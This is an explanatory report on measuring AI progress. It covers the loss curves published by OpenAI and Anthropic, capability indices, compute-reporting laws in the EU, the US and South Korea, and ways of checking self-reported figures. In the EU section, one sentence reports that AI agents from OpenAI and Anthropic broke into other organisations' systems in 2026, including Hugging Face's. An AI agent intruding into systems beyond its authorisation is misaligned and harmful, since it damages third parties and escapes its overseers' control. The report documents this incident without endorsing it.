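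These values are about a third of OpenAI's, but Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. For instance, a company could average its loss over tokens or over characters. If tokens averaged four characters, a loss of 0.9 per token would be 0.225 per character for the same predictions. The text used also affects the loss, because repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel.

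Dividing every loss value by four also divides both slopes by four, so the ratio between two slopes on the same curve doesn't depend on the unit. METR's ratio of about seven can therefore be compared with Anthropic's, which is much lower at about 2.4. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the unreleased November model. Anthropic's ratio uses only four points and depends on counting the unreleased model. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.013 in total, about half the drop from Mythos Preview to the November model.

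A curve that ends with unreleased models also looks a little steeper than one that contains only releases. Released models appear on a chart months after the company could first measure them, while internal models appear almost at once. Anthropic's August model, for example, had practically the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later. METR's fit avoids this problem, but a line drawn by eye to the last point on either chart does not.

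According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, posted at the same time that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and in many cases much less. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, is 1.5e26 FLOP. Either that estimate is too high or Anthropic has since reached better results with smaller runs. If the largest training runs had kept growing 5x a year from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025, they would have passed 4e27 by November 2026.

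McCandlish gave only a ceiling for "most" models, without saying which, and that ceiling also suits Anthropic's argument. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 1e26 FLOP in any one training run, because better algorithms now drive most of the gains. He therefore considers total compute a worse guide to a model's ability than loss. He adds that developers still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

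### Gains from reinforcement learning

Loss is a property of the base model, so it doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost identical losses (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), yet o3 is far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

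Those two scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI, an outside organization, calculates the original index. Comparing the two versions provides a check on Anthropic's scores that isn't possible for the losses.

| Model | Loss (developer's own units) | Anthropic's in-house index | Epoch AI's index | Epoch AI's 90% interval |
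|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 | fixed point of the scale |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 | 139.7–143.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

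For the models up to 2025, the two versions differ by less than 2 points. Epoch AI's figures therefore also put o3 well ahead of GPT-4o, though by 18 points instead of 22. GPT-4.5 is almost 10 points behind o3 despite its lower loss, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

Anthropic's score for Claude Fable 5, however, is 7.4 points above Epoch's and well outside Epoch's interval. Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration but tests OpenAI's models as the public can use them, which probably explains much of the gap. Epoch AI has measured frontier progress at 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about half a year of progress. It is also more than twice the 3-point lead that Anthropic's index gives Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra (179.4 against 176.4), so that lead is weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is ahead.

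The index also does not move in step with the loss over time. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Most of OpenAI's base models barely improved in that period. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but its index scores did not speed up to match. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in December 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 the following July, which is about 13 points a year. A point on the index may not represent the same amount of ability at 160 as at 130, so a sevenfold speed-up in the loss need not appear as sevenfold in the index, but it is still hard to argue from these numbers that OpenAI's models were improving seven times faster.

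Not every outside measure shows the 2024 acceleration either. Epoch AI also looked for it in an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no external tools, but found that a single straight line fitted best. One possible reason is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tight restrictions.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress in open-weight models loss does not capture. Open-weight developers release some of their base models, so Ivanov could calculate the losses himself. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, corrected for differences in tokenization, and fitted their ECI scores to base-model loss and release date. With loss held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points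 a year overall, so about 52% of the progress (interval 35% to 75%) did not come through lower loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models.

### Doubts about OpenAI's curve

OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small, according to Mowshowitz. A small sample makes each loss value less certain, but every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises the loss for all of them. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of more than 0.1 within a year. A bigger risk is that a small sample of one company's code may not represent text in general.

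The curve may also not correct for a change of *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer and longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict, so the study notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warn against comparing perplexity across vocabularies. Suppose 100 tokens of text have an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 90. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 95 tokens and the model predicts the text no better overall, the average becomes 0.947. That rise equals about two years of improvement at the pre-2026 rate. An uncorrected switch would therefore hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and exaggerate the later speed-up. It could not produce the 2026 fall by itself unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

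Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI tested its models on code, and developers have been training newer models on more code. The models' loss on code could then fall quickly while their general ability to predict text improved much less. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape but accepts that it's possible.

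Evidence from smaller models gives this worry some support. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the publicly known methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models by benchmark scores rather than by loss on one fixed dataset, because the models had learned from different data. At their largest training budget, 1e19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design had made it 3.7 times more efficient. If data is also the main source of improvement at OpenAI, its newer base models learned from different data than its older ones, which makes their losses on a fixed test set hard to interpret.

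Ivanov measured loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly affected his result. So for open-weight models, a test on code seems to work about as well as any other. But his result concerns the link between loss and capability, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's curve would bend as sharply on web text. OpenAI could settle that by scoring the same 13 models on a second dataset.

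Another objection accepts the measurements but disputes what they mean for the future. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research paying off at once. METR's line bends at almost exactly the same time. If gw is right, OpenAI applied a backlog of improvements and unused computing capacity in quick succession, and the fall should slow once it has used them up. gw doesn't claim certainty, but calls this the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it.

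OpenAI's loss curve gives some support to the backlog explanation. GPT-4.5 had already reached 0.876 in February 2025, so part of the later fall only brought the loss back to where it had been a year earlier. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.067 a year, which is three times the pre-2026 rate rather than seven. A backlog at OpenAI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. Some of the speed-up therefore probably reflects faster progress across the industry, but nine months of one company's models are not enough evidence that a rate of 0.156 a year will last.

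### What the publishers chose

OpenAI chose the test text, the 13 models and the publication date for its curve, and Anthropic chose the text, models and date for its own. Outsiders cannot recompute any value on either curve and can only compare the values with public data. Among OpenAI's models without reasoning, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4 and GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, a lower loss goes with a higher score on Epoch's index. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's values are right, because it tests only the order of the models and Epoch's scores were already public.

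The timing deserves some suspicion. At almost any point between GPT-4's release and the end of 2025, the same chart would have shown OpenAI making little progress in pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5. OpenAI published it after the line had turned sharply downwards, and Raschka welcomed it as evidence that pretraining "is not plateauing". If a company publishes a series only when its values are impressive, the data are missing not at random, with the whole series missing instead of single points. On the other hand, OpenAI included the flat years, which a company concerned only with its image could have left out. Pachocki's proposal also gave him a reason to publish during an acceleration, because that is when a limit would matter most. Anthropic's three Sonnet models, with identical loss and rising scores, are good evidence for the argument it was making.

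Adopting Pachocki's limits would make the series less reliable, because a developer close to a limit would benefit from a higher loss. Kaplan lists ways to raise it without harming the finished product, including changes to the last phase of pretraining or to the format of the test data. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would do the developer almost no harm, whereas lowering a model's benchmark scores would mean selling a worse product or lying about it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, since it gives some real words a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

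Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every leading developer's models, which would remove differences in test texts and units, though auditors would still have to check for tricks. Ivanov's study does this on a small scale for open-weight models, and his code is public. Developers of closed models would have to give the third party access to their base models.

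## Laws that require developers to report

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which loss values to publish and when. Reporting laws take away some of that choice. Since 2023, the US federal government, two US states, the European Union and South Korea have adopted rules that require AI developers to report some information. Of the rules that have not been revoked, only the EU AI Act requires developers to report how much compute they used to train a model. They report this figure to a regulator, which must keep it confidential.

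| Rule | Trigger | What developers must report | Who receives it | Public? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | model above 1e26 operations, or cluster above 1e20 operations per second | training plans, security, safety tests; location and power of clusters | Commerce Department | no | revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department's proposed rule (2024) | nearly the same | quarterly notices, then answers to questions | Commerce Department | no | never finalised |
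| EU AI Act: notification | model above 1e25 FLOP | training compute and how the developer estimated it | European Commission | no | applies since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | general-purpose model | parameters, compute, data, energy use | the Commission's AI Office, on request | no | same |
| EU AI Act: training summary | general-purpose model | summary of training content | everyone | yes | same |
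| California SB 53 | model above 1e26 operations | safety plans, model reports, incidents; no compute figure | the public; a state office for incidents | partly | took effect January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | generative AI offered in California | summary of training data; no compute figure | everyone | yes | took effect January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | model above 1e26 operations | safety plans, incidents; no compute figure | the public; a state office for incidents | partly | signed, takes effect January 2027 |
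| South Korea's AI Basic Act | model above 1e26 FLOP | results of safety measures; no compute figure | science ministry | no | took effect January 2026, with a grace period on fines |

### The US order of 2023

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. A company developing a model trained with more than 1e26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its current and planned training, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order did not list a model's total compute as a separate item to report.

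The order set a more exact duty for owners of large clusters, who had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in one data centre that could do 1e20 operations per second. That speed takes about 101,000 Nvidia H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 51,000 in 8-bit, and the order did not specify which to use. Either way, the reports would have covered the kind of site whose size Epoch AI now estimates by measuring cooling fans in satellite photographs.

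In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, companies would report whether they had carried out a training run above 1e26 operations, had acquired a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. The department would then send them questions, which they would have 30 days to answer. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Epoch estimates that the first models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP were Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which came out a month later. In September 2026 the White House reached a voluntary accord with AI companies, which provides for outside auditors.

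If the order had survived, the Commerce Department might now hold almost three years of filings on the largest training runs and clusters. Officials could use those figures to decide which companies to watch, but the public charts would probably look the same, because the Defense Production Act protects what companies file under it and the department planned to treat the answers as confidential.

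### The EU's three duties

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 1e23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. GPT-3 would have qualified. The guidelines aren't binding on companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

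The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread across the whole EU market. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that total, or of learning that the model will reach it. Because developers reserve chips long before they use them, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts. In the notification, the developer gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the figure.

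Developers may use any method as long as, in their own best judgement, the true value is within 30% of the reported one. If a developer reports 2.3e25 FLOP, the true value should be between 1.6e25 and 3.0e25. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, by comparison, has a range of a factor of 31 in either direction. The Commission suggests two methods, counting operations and multiplying chips by time. Outsiders use the same methods, but developers can look up the inputs.

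A developer whose model is above the threshold can still argue that it isn't among the most capable, and the Commission strongly advises supporting the argument with details such as the number of parameters and training examples. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists parameters, dataset size and compute among the criteria for doing so.

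The second duty is to keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the model's architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy consumption, and the Act's annex adds the number of parameters and the training time. Together these cover nearly everything that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. But the developer only has to hand over the documentation when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests it. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

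Companies that build products on a model receive separate documentation, which also covers the number of parameters. There could be thousands of such companies, so a precise number would not stay secret for long. The form in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that most of the relevant developers have signed, lets a developer give these companies a range instead. The top range is "more than one trillion", so they would learn little about the size of the largest closed models.

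Only the third duty produces information for the public. Every developer of a general-purpose model, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's July 2025 template requires developers to name large public datasets and the web domains they took the most text from. Developers report the amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and Llama 2's 2 trillion would both fall in the middle range.

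A range can still give a minimum for training compute if the number of active parameters is known. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and its 14.8 trillion training tokens would put it in the top range, which starts at 10 trillion. The minimum is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 10 trillion, or 2.2e24 FLOP, about two-thirds of the 3.3e24 calculated from the exact token count. This calculation isn't possible for a closed model, because the public summary doesn't include the number of active parameters.

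### What the EU has received since August 2025

All three duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not issue fines or formal demands. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. It still prefers to try these talks before using its formal powers.

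Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Grok 4, the largest entry in Epoch's database, came out in July 2025, so the Act won't require full documentation for it until more than two years after its release.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU. He reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she didn't name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

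More than 30 developers received a request, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. It describes two sets of requests, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other aimed especially at developers that had stayed away from the voluntary talks or had not published a training summary. If that is right, some developers still had not published the summary, the only public document, a year after it was due.

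The Commission has since concentrated on safety incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies as of 6 December and could open formal investigations before the end of the month. This focus is sensible for a safety regulator, but it does not help anyone waiting for compute figures.

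On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Yet the Commission would not even tell them which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection. A complete list would settle many of Epoch's guesses about which models passed 1e25 FLOP, but would not show by how much.

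The notifications should contain the numbers that AI trend charts have lacked since 2023, with a stated method and a modest margin of error. None of these numbers has reached the charts, which still rely on outsiders' estimates for most of the largest models.

The Commission could, for example, publish the number of notifications in each half-year and their median compute without naming any model. Statistics offices routinely publish similar summaries of company accounts. Publishing the largest figure would be riskier, because so few developers train models of that size that rivals could easily guess whose it was. A median of 30 models would reveal much less, and it would let outsiders check whether estimates like Epoch's run high or low.

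### State laws and South Korea

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 1e26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model above the threshold, they must also publish its release date, languages, intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Although coverage depends on compute, the law doesn't require developers to disclose how much they used, so a company could comply fully without revealing whether it had used 1.1e26 operations or ten times as many.

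New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same 1e26 threshold as California's law but a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither law requires developers to report a compute figure.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A government decree set the threshold for the act's safety duties at 1e26 FLOP of training compute. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry, but the results don't have to include training compute. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

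AB 2013, California's other law, has no compute threshold because it deals with training data. Developers of generative AI systems of any size offered to Californians must post a summary on their websites that gives the sources of the training data, the number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material.

Legislators weakened AB 2013 after introducing it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that industry groups objected that the definitions were vague and that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a general range. The law could have become a public source of dataset sizes, one of the three quantities on AI charts, but it can't show a trend with ranges.

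OpenAI responded with a short document that mentions public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube to Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every required item. xAI sued in federal court to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to speak, takes its trade secrets, and benefits competitors rather than consumers, who have no use for the information.

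### What a threshold reveals

Even if every government published the names of the models above its threshold, outsiders would learn only that each model exceeded it. Epoch estimates that the training compute of models above 1e25 FLOP ranges from just over that figure to 5e26, a fiftyfold difference.

The dates on which models first pass successive thresholds give some information about growth. By Epoch's figures, the first model above 1e25 FLOP was GPT-4, in March 2023, and the first above 1e26 was Grok 3, in February 2025. Calculated from those dates alone, record training compute grew tenfold in 23 months, or 3.3x a year. Epoch estimates that the two models used 2.1e25 and 4.6e26 FLOP, which is 22-fold growth, or about 5x a year. The dates give a lower rate because they ignore how far each model exceeded its threshold, and Grok 3 did so by a larger factor.

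A fixed threshold can also miss capable models, such as the 2026 Claude models that Anthropic's chief architect put below 1e26 FLOP. If his totals cover everything that SB 53 counts, the law's duties for each new frontier model wouldn't apply to those models.

A compute threshold gives some developers a reason to leave compute out of their totals, because crossing it brings extra work. In the EU, that work includes evaluating the model, reporting incidents and protecting the model from theft. The European Commission tries to prevent such omissions with detailed rules. Developers must include all compute that directly updates the model's parameters, as well as compute used to generate private synthetic data. If they generate 100 samples and keep the best ten, they must count the compute for all 100.

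They may leave out, among other things:

- compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs then train the new one
- compute used to train auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- compute for tests and for research that helped only by teaching the staff something

There are decent reasons for each of these exclusions. Nobody can trace all the machine-written text on the web, for example. But the exclusions also let developers plan a project to stay below the threshold. If a developer uses 8e24 FLOP to train a model and 3e24 to generate private synthetic data for it, the total is 1.1e25 and the developer must notify the Commission. If it made the synthetic data publicly accessible, the total for the same model would fall to 8e24 and it would not have to notify. The version of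 the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with the parent-model problem differently, by also covering models trained from a frontier model's outputs if that training cost more than $5 million in compute.

Developers of models near the 1e25 FLOP threshold, such as the 22 that Epoch could not confidently rule out, have the most to gain from a favourable count. A developer that used 3e26 FLOP can't get below the threshold by changing how it counts, and one that fails to notify risks a fine.

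The legal definition of training compute also differs from the one behind the charts. Epoch's trend covers the final training run, while the EU total includes compute used to generate private synthetic data. Adding the Commission's figures to the existing series would therefore raise the fitted growth rate, as other changes of method partway through a series do. Analysts would need both totals for at least a few models to join the two series properly.

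### Three fallacies about disclosure laws

Shen and colleagues, a Stanford group that includes two researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, want more openness. In a January 2026 paper, they argue that laws on training data often fail to produce it, and they identify three fallacies, each a gap between what such a law promises and what it does.

They call the first the *specification gap*, where the information a law requires can't achieve the law's aim. An author may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. AB 2013 only requires the developer to state whether its datasets include copyrighted material, and for most large models the answer is obviously yes. To help her, the law would have to let her submit the book and get a yes or no.

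The *enforcement gap* is the difference between imposing a duty and being able to enforce it. Advocates often compare AI disclosure to nutrition labels, so the paper examines how those labels work in the United States. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

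AB 2013 has even weaker enforcement provisions. It doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, and the California law that would probably apply caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure. An honest, detailed summary of training data could help a copyright owner sue, so a developer may reasonably decide that a vague one is safer. A regulator also can't easily catch a false summary, because it is extremely hard to tell from a finished model what data it was trained on.

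The third, the *impact gap*, remains even when disclosures are accurate. Ordinary users can't take in a complete account of a model's data, and they have no alternative if every good model learned from the same web text. Companies may also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. When US law required labels to mention sesame as an allergen, more products began to list it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty.

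All three gaps could affect compute reporting, but to different degrees. The EU notification has hardly any specification gap if its purpose is to identify risky models, since a confidential figure is enough for that, but the gap is total if its purpose is to inform the public. Enforcement is the more serious worry, because the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and the 30% accuracy rule relies on the developer's own judgement.

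### The case for mandates

The case for requiring disclosure is stronger for compute than for training data. A compute total is one number, and developers have to estimate it anyway to plan a training run. The Commission has already written a definition and a method. Consumers would not need to read the figure themselves, since Epoch and others already collect such numbers for the public. Shen and colleagues recommend disclosure to such intermediaries, who can interpret it. A mandatory public figure accurate to within 30% would be far more precise than current estimates.

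A mandate also weakens the competitive case for secrecy, since every rival has to publish too. xAI's complaint about competitors is weaker for a compute total, which reveals little about a model's design. If even that revealed too much, the law could delay publication by a year. The delay would protect companies' secrets while they mattered most and would have very little effect on a trend line covering a decade.

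Even weak mandates have produced some disclosure. In its AB 2013 statement, Google acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Hong Kong's listing process led to a better disclosure, the research computing costs of MiniMax and Z.ai. That process is financial regulation, under which companies already face auditors and liability for false statements.

The EU's penalties can also be much larger than California's. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Shen and colleagues accept that the European rules' enforcement mechanisms improve compliance, but doubt that the required information is detailed enough. They also warn against burdening small companies while large ones carry on as before. A duty that starts at 1e25 FLOP mostly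 avoids that problem, since a training run of that size costs tens of millions of dollars.

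## How a reported figure could be checked

Developers' EU notifications give the European Commission a compute figure for the largest models, but each developer calculates the figure and judges its accuracy itself. Regulators in other fields have relied on company reports for decades, and in some fields scientists can also measure what the companies report. Comparing the reports with the measurements gives an idea of how self-reported figures go wrong and how long the errors go unnoticed.

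### CFC-11, a banned gas

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas once used in foam insulation and refrigerators. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end all production of such gases by 2010. Governments report their production to the United Nations, and the reported total for CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, compared those reports with air measurements from remote sites, including Mauna Loa. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012. The fall should then have sped up as old foam ran out of gas, but by 2015–2017 it had slowed to about 1.0 part per trillion a year. All three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded the slowdown. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, the team calculated that emissions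 had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from 54,000 to 67,000.

The team then considered whether changes in air circulation had slowed the decline. More detailed simulations suggested that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half the calculated one. But circulation couldn't explain all of it, because the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which simulations with constant emissions didn't reproduce. Old foam was also an unlikely source, since it would have had to leak at twice the rate of 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it. After 2012, CFC-11 at Mauna Loa also began to rise and fall together with industrial gases from eastern Asia.

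A year later, researchers narrowed the search using stations nearer the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which record spikes when polluted air passes over. They calculated from these spikes that eastern mainland China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Nature Asia. That was 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The Conversation (2019) reports that Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal factories. By 2019 eastern China's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021).

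The official reports missed the new production entirely, and scientists found it only because their measurements did not depend on those reports. But the scientists took about six years to publish the discovery, and there were too few stations to locate the rest of the increase.

### Methane and toxic chemicals

*Assessment of methane emissions from the US oil and gas supply chain* (2018) scaled up ground measurements of methane at individual oil and gas facilities to the whole country, then checked the results against aircraft measurements over areas that produce about 30% of US gas. It estimated emissions in 2015 at 13 million tonnes, give or take 2 million, or 2.3% of all the gas produced. That is about 60% more than in the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) inventory. The researchers think the EPA's methods miss gas that escapes when equipment isn't working normally.

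DeSmog's *Methane Leaks from Oil and Gas 60% Higher Than EPA Estimates* (2018), from an environmental news site, attributes the EPA's low estimate to heavy reliance on industry self-reporting. That is probably too simple, because the EPA's inventory had also drawn on earlier work by some of the researchers who found the gap, according to Colorado State University's *Study finds U.S. oil and gas methane emissions 60 percent higher* (2018). If a standard method omits a source of emissions, every company that follows it will report too little, even if it is honest, and an auditor who checks only that companies followed the method will approve every report. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI developer had followed the Commission's counting rules without learning how much compute those rules leave out.

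The Toxics Release Inventory is closer still to the EU's system, because in it American factories report their own releases of listed chemicals to the EPA. One way to test such data relies on Benford's law, a pattern in many large collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude. The share of numbers beginning with the digit d is

share = log10(1 + 1/d)

In data that follow Benford's law, about 30% of figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who make up or guess numbers often don't reproduce this pattern.

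Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' emissions reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Factories had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops. They also checked both sets of figures against Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit should appear as the first digit of a number. For lead and nitric acid, the monitor readings fitted the law and the factories' reports did not, which suggests that some reports were inaccurate. The test can't identify which factories were wrong, or whether they were careless or dishonest. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied Benford's law to lead reports from before and after a change in regulation and found that they had become more accurate.

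A first-digit test would be almost useless for checking AI compute figures. If the Commission held 30 figures that followed Benford's law, about nine should begin with 1, but the number would often vary by chance from 5 to 13. The figures also probably don't follow Benford's law, because the compute of models above the EU's threshold spans less than two orders of magnitude.

### Cloud providers' records

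Cloud providers that rent chips to OpenAI, Anthropic and others record how many chips of each type a customer uses and for how long, because they need this information for billing. Outsiders can't measure a training run remotely, so *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud providers as record keepers, who could help verify what developers report.

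These records would supply the chips and hours needed for the hardware method but not the utilisation, so an outsider could still overestimate compute by a factor of about two, as could have happened with DeepSeek-V3. A bill also may not separate the final training run from experiments or from serving customers. It would mainly be useful for setting an upper limit, since a developer cannot use more compute than its chips could have delivered in the hours it paid for.

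No public body routinely collects such records today. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs by them. It had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office a year later, and the rule would not have covered American customers such as OpenAI. The reporting duties in the EU, California, New York and South Korea fall on developers. Google and Meta would often be both provider and developer, so their records would not be independent.

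Financial accounts already provide a weaker version of this check. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article from early November, that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month. Companies listed in the United States must publish audited accounts, which could show what Anthropic spends on computing, as MiniMax's and Z.ai's filings did. That would give outsiders an audited dollar figure, though converting it into FLOP would still require assumptions.

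### Comparison with chip and power estimates

Outsiders can compare a reported figure with Epoch AI's chip and power estimates without anyone's permission. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 1e26 FLOP that took 20 days at a site with about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. At their 16-bit peak speed, those chips could do 1.7e26 FLOP in 20 days, so the run would have needed 58% utilisation. That is above the usual 30–50%, which would justify asking the developer how it reached the figure.

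It would not justify an accusation, though. If the site had 1.4 times as many chips as estimated, an error within Epoch's usual range, the utilisation would be 42%, which is ordinary. The check works best against a figure that is far too high and is much worse at catching one that is too low, because a developer can have many reasons for using only part of a site.

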